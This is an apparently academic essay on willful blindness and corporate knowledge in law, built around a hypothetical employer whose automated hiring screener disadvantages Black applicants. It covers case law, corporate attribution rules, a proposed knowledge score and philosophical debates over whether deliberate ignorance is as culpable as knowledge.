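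On the other reading, a decision not to test is itself the deliberate action. The Supreme Court's own opinion gives this reading some support. A footnote lists the formulas of the appeals courts that, in the Court's view, already agreed on its two requirements. The Eighth Circuit's formula covers a defendant who had facts in front of her suggesting that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate" them. If that is enough, an intentional omission can count as a deliberate action. The Court also cited its 1899 decision about bank officers who certify cheques against empty accounts. That decision said an officer acts willfully if he purposely keeps himself ignorant of whether the customer has money in the bank, which he could do just by not checking the ledger.

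The narrow reading fits the Court's words better, while the broad one fits the authorities it relied on. The employer's records might make it unnecessary to choose between them. If nobody ever proposed a test, or if she postponed one because her staff were busy and then forgot about it, the employer looks like Janis. If an analyst offered to run one and she answered that she would rather not have the result in writing, then she did act to avoid learning the truth. The same goes for cancelling a test already booked, or asking the vendor to leave the breakdown by race out of its monthly report. A departure from routine would also count against her. If the employer checks all its other selection methods for racial disparities and exempts only the screener, that is like changing one's route to work to avoid seeing something.

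A partial check might not protect an employer from a finding of willful blindness. Jewell searched three parts of the car but did not investigate the strange gap. An employer that is worried about racial differences in its screener's results, but tests only for accuracy, has done something similar.

English law, where the doctrine appeared around the 1860s, puts more weight on motive. The Ninth Circuit quoted the English scholar Glanville Williams, who said that the rule applies to someone who suspects a fact and deliberately omits to enquire because he wishes to remain in ignorance. An omission is enough, but the person must have wanted to be able to deny knowledge later. Williams warned that any wider rule would be indistinguishable from negligence. The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test in Sansregret v. The Queen (1985) and R. v. Briscoe (2010), asking whether a person saw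 the need for an inquiry but declined to make it because he did not want to know the truth. A prosecutor in London or Toronto would therefore not have to identify any act by the head of recruitment, but would have to show that she skipped the test in order not to know. The prosecution would fail if she skipped it only because it was the busy season.

### Operators who call their algorithms indifferent

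Online platforms have often argued instead that they are not answerable for what users do with the service because their algorithms treat all content alike.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. The companies' algorithms had recommended the group's material to users. Because the case had not gone to trial, the Supreme Court accepted as true that the companies knew the group was using their platforms, but it still unanimously rejected the claim. In the Court's view, the algorithms were part of a general infrastructure that matched any content with users likely to want it, and the companies had stood by without giving the attack the knowing, substantial help that the statute required.

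The Court went further in a 2026 copyright case. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices that customers were illegally sharing music. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019, and an appeals court later threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits (Correct)*). On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. The majority held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads this as apparently abandoning an older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was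 enough.

Willful blindness can at most stand in for knowledge, so if knowledge is not enough for liability, willful blindness isn't either. Cox therefore had no need to avoid learning of infringement. Pentalpha would not necessarily win today, however, because patent law has its own statutory rules on contributory infringement and copyright law does not, as Crouch (2026) points out in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*.

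Neither ruling would help the employer much, because Twitter and Cox supplied services that other people misused, while the employer itself rejects the applicants. The vendor can more plausibly compare itself to them, but its screener does harm even when customers use it as instructed. Whether an algorithm is indifferent also depends on what it does, as the health software that predicted cost shows.

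A German court drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the use of an algorithm. Fraudsters had used the logo of a financial website and a picture of its founder in Facebook and Instagram advertisements for dubious investments. According to CNA's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook*, the website's operator reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the content. In a ruling dated 16 September 2026, the court ordered Meta to remove the advertisements, pay damages and disclose what it had earned from them. Meta disagrees with the decision and can still appeal.

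Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for other people's illegal content if it does not know about the content and removes it promptly after learning of it. The court refused Meta this defence because Meta's algorithms and advertising practices give it control over the content, which a purely chronological feed would not. Sabah's *Meta dolandırıcılık reklamlarından sorumlu*, a Turkish newspaper report, identifies the court as Frankfurt's regional court and adds that the judges also pointed to Meta's automated advertising auctions. The judges relied on a June ruling by the European Court of Justice.

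In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) argues that platforms' protection from liability should continue to depend on knowledge. Ranking algorithms run automatically, and nobody at a platform reviews each item. If ranking content counts as knowing about it, she says, a platform would have to know about everything illegal on its service. She argues that platforms would then use algorithms less, which would hurt small businesses that rely on targeted advertising but would not deter fraudsters.

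This objection is strong for advertisements that nobody had reported, but weaker for those the website's operator had reported, because Meta then had notice in the ordinary way and 62 days is hard to describe as prompt. A court could hold Meta liable for those without any theory about algorithms. Johnson's description of the ruling is also questionable. According to CNA, the court held that Meta's control took away the defence, whether or not Meta knew about the advertisements. It did not infer that knowledge from the ranking. The holding still needs to be justified, but the justification has to be about control.

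### Firms that never become suspicious enough

Every version of willful blindness requires a suspicion, so the doctrine doesn't cover a firm that never forms one. Imagine a competitor that bought the same screener and never looks at who is on its shortlists. It turns away just as many Black applicants, but nobody there suspects a problem with the screener. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if a defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". So a manager who pays attention to who gets interviewed, but doesn't act on what she sees, exposes her firm to a charge that the competitor escapes.

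Rollin Perkins, an American criminal law scholar whom both sides cited in Jewell, thought the Model Penal Code too lenient on this point. His example was a buyer who has had warning that goods may be stolen, forms no belief either way and deliberately avoids finding out. Under the Code, this buyer would not count as knowing that the goods are stolen.

The gap is wider for a company that uses many systems. Suppose it has twenty automated tools, and its managers reasonably think that each has a 10% chance of discriminating unlawfully. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one tool discriminates is about 88%. The managers understand that their company is highly likely to be discriminating somewhere, and they agree never to test any of the tools so that they won't find out where. But the invented statute requires knowledge about a particular tool, and the managers have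 only a 10% suspicion about each, so a prosecutor who took the tools one at a time would fail on every one.

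## What it takes for a company to know something

So far we have assumed that the employer suspects whatever its head of recruitment suspects. A court would need a rule for attributing her beliefs to the company. A company can sign contracts and pay fines, but it has no beliefs apart from those of the people who work for it, and for over a century courts have differed on which of those people count.

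The choice of rule matters most when no one person knows all the relevant facts. Suppose the head of recruitment never looked at the shortlists, and three junior employees each know one fact. An administrator who logs applications knows that a quarter of the applicants are Black. A recruiter knows that hardly any of the people she interviews are Black. An analyst who manages the vendor's contract knows that the screener alone decides who gets an interview. Anyone who heard all three facts would immediately suspect that the screener disadvantages Black applicants, but the three employees have never discussed what they know with each other.

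### Whose knowledge counts

The broadest of the usual American rules is respondeat superior, which *Operational Agency* summarises as holding a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. The rule attributes an employee's state of mind to the company along with her acts. If the head of recruitment suspects the screener is biased and refuses a test, the employer is willfully blind because she is, and the same would be true if she were a junior recruiter. But the rule can't help a prosecutor in the case of the three employees, because none of them knows or suspects that the screener is biased, so none has a guilty state of mind to attribute to the company.

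English courts long used a narrower rule. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised cheap washing powder, ran out of the cheap packs and charged a customer full price. The store manager should have caught the mistake. Tesco had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the manager was another person, because only the people at the top who formed the company's "directing mind and will" counted as Tesco. The defence concerned precautions, but lawyers came to treat the case as the main authority on whose state of mind belongs to a company.

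Six weeks after the decision, an MP complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large concern to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 May 1971 vol 817 cc12-4*, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

Under this rule the head of recruitment is probably in the store manager's position, and her employer could be guilty in Chicago but not in London for the same conduct. A small firm whose owner runs the screener himself gets no such protection, since he is plainly its directing mind. So the rule favours large companies, where staff several levels below the board make the decisions about hiring software.

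Parliament has since largely bypassed the old test. Under that test, the guilty person was typically a board-level director or someone with ultimate control, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. A 2023 Act made companies liable for offences by senior managers too, but only for listed economic crimes such as fraud. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 of the new Act extends this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026, provided the manager was acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. A head of recruitment who chose the screener and runs the hiring process has a good chance of qualifying.

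But section 250 applies only if a senior manager commits an offence, and if the offence requires knowledge, that manager must have it. The reform widens the group of people whose knowledge can make a company guilty, but prosecutors still can't combine what several of them know. The employer in the case of the three junior employees is therefore no easier to convict than before.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed employees' knowledge to be combined, to some extent, and attributed to their company. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in a single visit by using several cheques, each for less, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the other parts, then the bank knew all of it, and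 the appeals court approved. Companies divide knowledge among their employees when they divide up work, and the judges did not want a company to be able to plead ignorance for that reason. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes this doctrine of collective knowledge as treating the company, in effect, as a distributed information system.

By this rule the employer knows all three facts, but it doesn't follow that it knows the screener marks Black applicants down. The facts are good evidence for that conclusion, but somebody has to draw it, and nobody has. A court could go further and treat the company as knowing every conclusion that its pooled facts support. That would be constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who could and should have found out. A statute that punishes only actual knowledge would then lose most of its purpose.

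Combining what different employees know and do is even riskier with willful blindness. Facts can be pooled across a workforce fairly safely, but at least one person must have the motive for avoiding the truth. Suppose a recruiter suspects the screener and tells no one, while the finance director, who has heard nothing about it, cancels all software testing to save money. A court that puts the two together could conclude that the company had a suspicion and took a deliberate step that kept it from learning the truth, even though nobody there avoided anything because of a suspicion.

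### Treating the software as part of the company

Another approach looks at how the company operates rather than at what its employees thought. Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, calls her version "systems intentionality". She argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems it sets up and keeps running. If a shop's tills add a small fee to every bill for five years, it is hard to believe that the shop didn't mean to charge it, even if no employee admits to having had the idea. Perrier places Bant among scholars who regard a company's databases and algorithms as parts of its mind and not just as tools.

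The idea suits Robodebt, because averaging people's incomes was the scheme's method, but it suits the screener less well. The employer's hiring system is evidently meant to select people for interview who will stay, and it would run the same way whether or not it marked Black applicants down. Its design is therefore little evidence of what the employer knew. A later change might be stronger evidence, for instance if the employer took race out of the monthly report after the first complaints.

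*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) proposes that US law treat what a company's algorithm does as the company's own action. Diamantis argues that companies act through their employees because they control and benefit from what employees do, and that they also control and benefit from what their algorithms do. His proposal doesn't make the algorithm a legal person, an idea he rejects partly because an algorithm has no body to jail and no money to take. One of his examples is Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot crushed in 2015 after it entered a part of a car plant where it wasn't supposed to be. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier negligent act that led to her death. The proposal would give people like him a more direct claim, though they would still have to show which company controlled the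 robot.

With hiring, nobody doubts that the employer is the one rejecting people, but a culpable state of mind is missing. In an article the year before, Diamantis had argued for inferring such states of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms produced them. A thousand lopsided rejections could then count against the employer even if no employee had noticed the bias. But an employer that knows about the bias, one that avoids knowing and one that has never thought about it will all produce the same thousand rejections. If the pattern alone is enough, all three will be treated the same.

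A defender of the proposal could include the employer's reactions to complaints in the pattern. Carrying on after thirty complaints is different conduct from carrying on after none. I think this is the right reply, but it brings back the question of who read the complaints and how they understood them.

In a newer variation, *Operational Agency* treats a system's goals as a stand-in for intent and its safety features as a stand-in for care. The screener's goal is retention, which suggests no intent to discriminate, but the lack of any check for racial disparities suggests carelessness. Courts that inferred intent from a system's goal would tend to clear any employer whose harm came from a badly chosen proxy, as most of it does in this example.

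### Models whose reasons nobody can read

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) doubts that courts can find intent at all once a model is opaque enough. Experts can probe what he calls a weak black box and roughly rank the factors in its decisions by importance, but they can't produce even a rough ranking for a strong one.

Bathaee starts from a case in which the old methods worked. A trader named Coscia tried to move prices with a program that placed large orders and withdrew them before anyone could accept. Prosecutors could prove his intent because the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Bathaee then imagines a neural network whose creator tells it only to make money. It learns to place and withdraw orders, and to repost news on Twitter around the time of its trades. Nobody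 instructed it to do either, so its creator can truthfully say that he intended to make a profit and was surprised by the rest.

Bathaee argues that this defeats three kinds of legal test. The first depends on whether a person intended a result, as in Coscia's case. The second depends on the reasons behind a decision, which nobody can extract from an opaque model. The third keeps a claim out of court unless the claimant can show intent at the start. Under Washington v. Davis (1976), for example, a neutral law that falls more heavily on one race is unconstitutional only if there is discriminatory intent. If a judge follows a sentencing model that has learned the bias in past sentences, neither the judge nor the model has that intent.

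The argument is strong when a court needs to know why a system did something, but much weaker when it needs to know what the employer knew, because an employer can find out whom its screener rejects without finding out why. The employer may have had no way to predict the bias before launch, but after six months it can check the shortlists. Bathaee's trader could likewise claim surprise the first time his network withdrew an order, but that claim would be hard to believe by the five-hundredth time.

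Bathaee's proposed remedy partly addresses this. When software only assists a person, he would have courts give more weight to that person's intent. When it acts alone, he would make liability easier to prove and have it depend on how transparent the model is, what limits its users set and how vigilantly they monitored it. An employer that interviews the screener's top-ranked candidates without checking the ranking would be closer to the second case, and its failure to monitor would count against it.

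### Perrier's score

Perrier tries to quantify corporate knowledge. The starting point is extended cognition, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers' theory that a notebook or phone a person relies on can be part of that person's mind. Perrier argues that if a company's records and software are part of its mind in the same way, then what the company knows depends on how easily and reliably it can get answers from them.

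Any procedure for getting an answer can go wrong in three places. It can miss relevant records (retrieval error), a language model that summarises the records can make something up (generation error), and the final check can reach the wrong verdict (verification error). If these errors are independent, they combine as follows:

Total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

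Perrier then marks the procedure down for being slow:

Score = (1 − total error) / (1 + cost / reference time)

The reference time depends on the context, and a test that takes exactly that long loses half its score. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among the tests available to it. If that score reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

Suppose the employer can test its screener for bias in 2 hours, and the reference time is 40 hours. The test has a retrieval error of 0.02, no generation error because it uses no language model, and a verification error of 0.05. Total error is 1 − 0.98 × 1 × 0.95, or 0.069. The score is 0.931 (1 − 0.069) divided by 1.05 (1 + 2/40), or about 0.89. If the same test took 400 hours, the divisor would be 11 and the score about 0.08.

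For actual knowledge, Perrier requires the company to have run the test, and uses cautious error estimates that allow for small samples. If the 0.05 came from 200 trial cases, the suggested formula raises it to about 0.14 at 95% confidence, and the score drops to about 0.81. Constructive knowledge requires only that a good test was available. Perrier's example is a company that uses a type of hiring screening tool that researchers have found to be biased, and never runs a routine check. Willful blindness requires a very cheap and reliable test that the company deliberately declined to run.

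This is a sensible way to organise an argument about constructive knowledge. A company that claims it could not have found something out should have to say how long the search would have taken and how often it would have gone wrong. But the score leaves out the suspicion and the avoidance that Global-Tech requires for willful blindness. The employer whose head of recruitment refused the test scores 0.89, and so does a competitor with the same records where nobody suspected anything. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a bank about suspicious transactions and a manager orders staff not to run any new searches. The case against the bank rests on the warning and the order, and the score adds only that the search would have been easy.

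Nobody has set the thresholds either, and the reference time matters just as much. With a threshold of 0.7, the same employer knows about the bias if the reference time is 40 hours but not if it is 4 hours, because the 2-hour test then scores 0.62.

Perrier also makes some mistakes in applying the formulas. A high score requires both a trivial cost and a minimal error, but Perrier's conditions for willful blindness are a trivial cost "and/or" a minimal error, and Perrier concludes from them that the score must be close to 1. An instant test that is wrong half the time scores about 0.5, and a perfect test that takes 400 hours scores 0.09.

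In another example, a manufacturer monitors whether a medical device fails less than 0.05% of the time and finds a failure rate of 0.1%. Perrier writes that the resulting low score means the claim of safety is false, but the formula doesn't include a test's result. Fast, reliable monitoring scores high whatever failure rate it finds, and a low score shows only that the monitoring is slow or unreliable. For the same reason, the employer's bias test gives 0.89 for both "the screener is biased" and "the screener is not biased", so the company counts as knowing both unless someone adds the result.

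Perrier also ran a simulation, and rightly calls it a toy. It used 62 invented documents and four propositions to compare a company that searches by keyword with one that uses a language model. Some of the documents hid wrongdoing behind euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. A keyword search was likely to miss these, and did on two of the four propositions. On the other two, both companies found the answer, and the keyword company scored about 0.63 against 0.83 only because its simulated searches took about six seconds and the other company's took about two. Those figures imply a reference time of ten seconds. With a reference time of twenty seconds, the keyword company would have scored about 0.77 and passed the simulation's threshold of 0.7.

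A company can also lower its own score. If the employer stops recording applicants' race, anyone testing the screener would have to reconstruct the data by hand, and the test would take 400 hours instead of 2. The employer's score would fall from 0.89 to 0.08, and on a simple reading of the model, it would know less and have less to answer for. Perrier would resist that reading, since the paper lists disabling a search index that holds incriminating data as an example of willful blindness. But to find the employer willfully blind on this basis, a court would have to compare its score before and after the change, and ask who made the change and why.

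## Whether deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge

The Ninth Circuit gave little argument in Jewell for its claim that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable. Husak and Callender named this claim the equal culpability thesis in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, states the thesis by comparing two people who commit the same prohibited act and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The thesis holds that the ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows.

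If the thesis is true, the employer is no less blameworthy than an otherwise identical employer that ran the test, learned that the screener marks Black applicants down, and kept using it.

It is hard to see why deliberate ignorance should be as blameworthy as knowledge. Suppose two couriers each carry a package of drugs. One is almost certain that it contains drugs, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, judges the nearly certain courier more culpable, because he was willing to act despite a much higher risk of committing a crime. But the head of recruitment is also less certain than her counterpart at the twin, so by the same reasoning she is less culpable for using the screener. If the two are equally culpable, something about her refusal to test it must make up the difference.

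One could avoid the puzzle by defining knowledge broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability, as the Model Penal Code does. Sarch thinks this draws the line in the wrong place. A person who sees a 30 or 40% chance that something is true can deliberately avoid finding out, and the Code does not count him as knowing it. Yet it does count someone who puts the chance at 60% and has no feasible way to investigate, although he has avoided nothing.

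The employer also has to be compared with an employer that acts knowingly in the same circumstances. Showing that it is as bad as somebody who could be convicted of a knowing offence is not enough. Sarch imagines a secretary who knowingly helps with a fraud because her domineering boss bullies her into it. The pressure is not enough for a legal defence, but it greatly reduces her blame. An accountant who was slightly lazy about a crooked client might be just as culpable as she is, but nobody would say that his laziness amounts to knowledge of the fraud.

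### Counting the failure to investigate

Sarch's main example is the chief executive of a company called CarCo, who correctly suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject again.

According to Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch finds two wrongs in acting with deliberate ignorance: ordinary recklessness and the breach of a duty to inform oneself. A person acquires this duty on realising that what she plans to do may harm interests the law protects. Sarch measures culpability by the least disregard for those interests that would explain why an otherwise well-motivated person acted as the wrongdoer did. Someone who declines to investigate and then goes ahead has missed two chances to avoid the harm, which usually takes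 more disregard than missing one. When investigating would have been easy and there was no good reason not to, the extra disregard can make a reckless person as culpable as a knowing one.

This explains why the thesis holds in some cases and fails in others. In a contrasting case, a mother called Patty has just reconciled with her adult son, who has a history of trouble with the law. He asks her to drive a sealed crate across town. She worries that it contains something illegal, but after much agonising she decides not to look because she thinks it would destroy his trust in her. The crate contains drugs. Patty should probably have looked, but she had a much better reason not to than the chief executive did, so her failure adds less to her blame. The employer's case is closer to CarCo's, since a test would take only a few days and put nothing comparable at risk.

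Agule doubts that missed chances can be added up in this way. He imagines that Jewell met the stranger in Ensenada, nearly two hours' drive from the border, and had no means of discovering what the car contained. Several times during the drive, Jewell thinks that he is very likely carrying contraband, and each time he keeps going. Agule agrees that this takes more disregard than a short drive, but it seems wrong to convict Jewell of a knowing offence when he never avoided learning anything. If only missed chances mattered, an employer with no way to test its screener could become a knowing discriminator just by repeatedly worrying that the screener discriminates.

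Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, raises a related worry about an arsonist who plans to burn down a building that may be occupied. Since nothing could justify the fire, nothing could justify skipping the check either, and the arsonist might count as knowing that people were inside unless he had searched every room. This is less of a problem for the employer, because hiring people is lawful and useful unless the screener is biased, so we can ask how much checking is reasonable, as we can't with arson.

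### What the employer would have done if it had known

Yaffe (2018) defends the doctrine differently. He argues that knowledge matters to culpability because acting with it shows how little weight a person gives to other people's interests, and that failing to inquire shows the same disregard. He supports this with a formal model. A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how his claim could be true.

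Suppose that keeping the screener for the rest of the season saves $40,000. Black applicants will lose $200,000 in wages if the screener is biased, and the head of recruitment thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. The twin knows about the bias, so it has a reason to keep using the screener only if it values each dollar the applicants lose at less than 20 cents of its own money. An employer that could not test the screener would expect the applicants to lose $120,000, which is 60% of $200,000. It would keep using the screener if it valued each dollar of that expected loss at less than 33 cents, so its conduct shows less disregard than the twin's.

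If the employer can test the screener for free, refusing the test shows as much disregard for the applicants as carrying on with full knowledge. An employer that valued the applicants' dollar at 25 cents would want the test, because it would count their $200,000 as $50,000 and would give up the $40,000 if the result were bad. Only an employer that values their dollar at 20 cents or less would carry on whatever the result. If the test cost $6,000, an employer might refuse it while valuing the applicants' dollar at up to 25 cents, so refusing would show slightly less disregard.

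In *Ignorance Lost*, Sarch replies that Yaffe probably relies on adding up culpability too, without saying so. Another difficulty is that people sometimes refuse a test because the result would matter to them. The head of recruitment may avoid the test because she knows she would scrap the screener the same day if she read a bad result, and she doesn't want to have to. Her refusal looks like indifference to the applicants in the calculation, but she cares enough about them to fear what she might learn.

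Some legal theorists suggest asking whether the person would have done the same thing with full knowledge. Luban (2009), in *Contrived ignorance*, discusses a 1980 fraud in which two businessmen forged leases to inflate the value of their company's contracts, then used an unsuspecting law firm to close loans worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose instead that the lawyers had suspected the forgery and decided not to ask. Their ignorance affected what they did only if they would have refused to close the loans had they known. If they would have closed them anyway for the fees, it is hard to see why their ignorance should reduce their blame. By this test, deliberate ignorance would be as blameworthy as knowledge for an employer that would have kept a screening tool it knew to be biased, but not for one that would have scrapped it.

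Greenberg, in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, gives a reason why this might matter. He thinks ignorance excuses only when it explains what a person did. If you drive over your neighbour's dog because you didn't know it was asleep under your car, your ignorance explains the accident. If you do it because you are blind drunk, you may be equally unaware of the dog, but the drink explains the accident. Similarly, an employer that keeps the screener and refuses the test, both to save money, can't truthfully say that it kept the screener because it didn't know. But this reasoning doesn't cover the manager who would have scrapped the screener had she known, because her ignorance helps explain why she carried on. If she has no excuse, it must be because she brought the ignorance on herself.

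What a person would have done can also be a poor guide to how bad her actual conduct was. Patty might love her son so much that she would have driven the crate even if he had told her it was full of drugs. That doesn't obviously make her as bad as a dealer. In a stranger example, Joe forgets to put out his campfire and starts a forest fire. Thinking about campfire safety enrages him, so if he had remembered the campfire, he would have used it to burn down the park. Joe would have caused the fire whether or not he remembered, but he isn't an arsonist, because he actually caused it by forgetting.

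### Comparing motives

Some theorists look at why the person avoided the truth. As Simons quotes them, Husak and Callender count someone as willfully ignorant only if he consciously wants to remain ignorant in order to escape blame or liability. He must also have had good reason for his suspicion and a quick, reliable and ordinary way to check it. Even then, they would punish him less than someone who knew. CarCo's chief executive may have wanted only to pay for his headquarters. If so, he falls outside the definition. That seems too generous to him, because caring more about a building than about whether his company is committing fraud is not much better than wanting a defence.

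Wieland allows for any motive, so willful ignorance can be more or less blameworthy than knowledge. Willfully ignorant people may be protecting a defence, preserving a comfortable life, unable to face the truth, or just lazy. Some knowing wrongdoers lack the strength to do the right thing, some do not care, and a few want to do wrong. The twin might have kept its screener because a timid manager could not bring herself to tell the board, or because the board was glad to have fewer Black employees. The employer could be more blameworthy than the timid manager but less so than the board. Wieland therefore rejects the thesis as a general claim but accepts it wherever the motives are equally bad.

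To compare motives, he asks whether the person would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. If Patty's son had not been a drug dealer, she would have had nothing to do with the crate. The earlier test for the head of recruitment works the same way. If she would delete a free breakdown of scores by race instead of opening it, the busy season was not the real reason.

This is a good way to expose excuses, but it doesn't give a precise measure. Wieland suggests that two people's motives are equally bad if they would fail to do right in the same number of easier situations, but nobody knows how to count those situations. The result also depends on how much easier the imagined situation is. A very profitable company might test its screener if testing were free but refuse if it cost $500. The company would do right in an easier situation, but its motives still aren't good, because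 it won't spend $500 to find out whether it is discriminating.

Even where the employer and the twin are equally blameworthy, they may be blameworthy for different things. Child thinks that hiding from a difficult decision about whether to break the law is different from making that decision knowingly, and that the law should distinguish the two, perhaps by creating a separate offence. Agule similarly asks why a court could not convict someone of an aggravated kind of recklessness instead of pretending that he knew. Some offences, including Jewell's, appear to have no version that requires only recklessness, so without the pretence he would have gone free. But Agule thinks the pretence is especially unfair in such cases, because people who read "knowingly" in a statute have no warning that it also covers deliberate ignorance.

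### Good reasons for not looking

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that some people are right to remain ignorant. One of her examples is a criminal defence lawyer who suspects that his client is lying and avoids finding out for certain. If lawyers had to investigate their own clients, people accused of crimes could not rely on having someone to present their side. Like the drug courier, the lawyer deliberately avoids knowledge, but he has a justification that the courier lacks.

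Simons describes a less noble example, a driver named Heredia, who claimed that she was already on a highway and could not safely stop when she first suspected there were drugs in her car. In other cases, the justification falls just short. Sarch describes a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would keep a valuable drug from a great many others. Even if this decision is wrong, the manufacturer is not as bad as one that sells the drug knowing that those patients will suffer severe harm.

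An employer might claim a justification of this kind for not recording applicants' race or sex, even though testing a screener for bias requires that data. The employer might argue that applicants should not have to disclose this information to get a job, and that recruiters cannot act on what they never see. If the employer adopted the policy before there was any suspicion that the screener was biased, its ignorance is not willful.

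The policy is harder to defend once the head of recruitment has noticed that hardly any of the people at interview are Black. Her concern for privacy is a reason to keep applicants' race out of their files, but a weak reason not to ask applicants to fill in a voluntary form that recruiters never see. Such a form would also address the worry about biased recruiters. On Sarch's account, the employer has breached its duty if it failed to use a reasonable method of this kind that was available. Wieland would ask what the employer would do if an applicants' group collected the data and offered it the totals. An employer that really cares about privacy could accept them, since nobody would have to disclose anything further.

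Even if there were no acceptable way to collect the data, that would justify only the employer's ignorance, and the employer would still need a reason to keep using the screener. The lawyer in Hellman's example has such a reason, because the client's right to a defence is a reason both to avoid the question and to keep defending him. Privacy is a reason not to collect the data, but it isn't a reason to use the screener, because the employer could respect privacy fully by not collecting the data and going back to reading applications.

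### Letting ignorance continue

The ignorant person in the cases so far has decided not to know, but many people never quite decide. Every Monday the head of recruitment means to order the test, knowing she probably won't get round to it, and every Monday something more urgent comes up. She isn't trying to stay ignorant, so under most definitions of willful blindness she does not count as avoiding the truth.

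Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, proposes the Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle for such people. He is thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants, who have an incentive to remain ignorant of their clients' frauds without making any conscious effort to do so. According to Child, the principle requires at least two occasions on which the person recklessly failed to inform herself, followed by an act that was itself reckless about the same fact. If these failures together show as much disregard as knowledge would, the law should treat her as if she knew. Courts already let willful ignorance stand in for knowledge because they think it equally culpable, so Sarch argues that consistency requires them to do the same for any other equally culpable ignorance.

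By this principle, the head of recruitment might count as knowing after two months of Monday shortlists. But Child points out that omissions are difficult to count. Her failure to order the test could be eight omissions or a single one lasting eight weeks. Since the principle depends on repetition, it needs a way to decide which. The weekly shortlists might provide one, because each gives her new evidence and a new chance to act on it.

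The principle may also apply to the company that never tests any of its twenty tools, since it has passed up twenty opportunities to investigate. Sarch allows wrongs to be added together only if they show disregard for the same protected interests. The company's failures arguably meet this condition, since all twenty tools could discriminate against applicants by race. A critic could still insist on judging each failure separately.

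However, it does not cover the competitor where nobody has ever suspected anything, because a person cannot be reckless about a risk she has never noticed. For such cases, Sarch has a weaker rule, which treats some people who were negligently unaware of a risk as though they had been reckless. The rule concerns motivated ignorance, so it would cover the competitor only if its managers had something to gain from not noticing. Even then, they would count as reckless rather than knowing. Child thinks this already goes too far, since the same reasoning might make a schoolteacher a reckless accomplice for carelessly failing to look into a violent pupil's behaviour.

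Sarch also extends his theory to companies. When employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant, he would attribute the missing knowledge to the company. In the earlier example, a recruiter suspected the screener and told no one. If she kept quiet so that her manager would not have to deal with it, the company could count as knowing what the manager would have learned. The extension applies only if at least one person meant to obstruct the information or recklessly allowed it to be lost, so a company is not treated as culpable by combining the states of mind of innocent employees.

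### When nobody seems to be responsible

All of these accounts depend on there being a person who did something wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. We ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, it may do things that neither could have foreseen. It seems unfair to blame them for these, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. The screener could produce one if it retrained itself every night on the latest staff records and began to mark Black applicants down six weeks after launch.

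John Danaher, another philosopher, replies that we have some reason to welcome such gaps. Some choices are tragic because whoever makes them must wrong somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients must let one of them down, and may feel guilty for years. Handing the choice to a machine might spare her that guilt, but it would leave nobody to hold responsible. This is a serious consideration for ventilators, but it doesn't help the employer, which can stop using the screener without wronging anyone.

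Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a problem easily mistaken for a responsibility gap. They imagine a department chair who wants to abolish a subject called phlogiston studies and has the authority to do so, but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of its known opponents. When the subject's defenders complain, the chair says it was the committee's decision. Responsibility seems to have moved to the committee, although the chair arranged the outcome.

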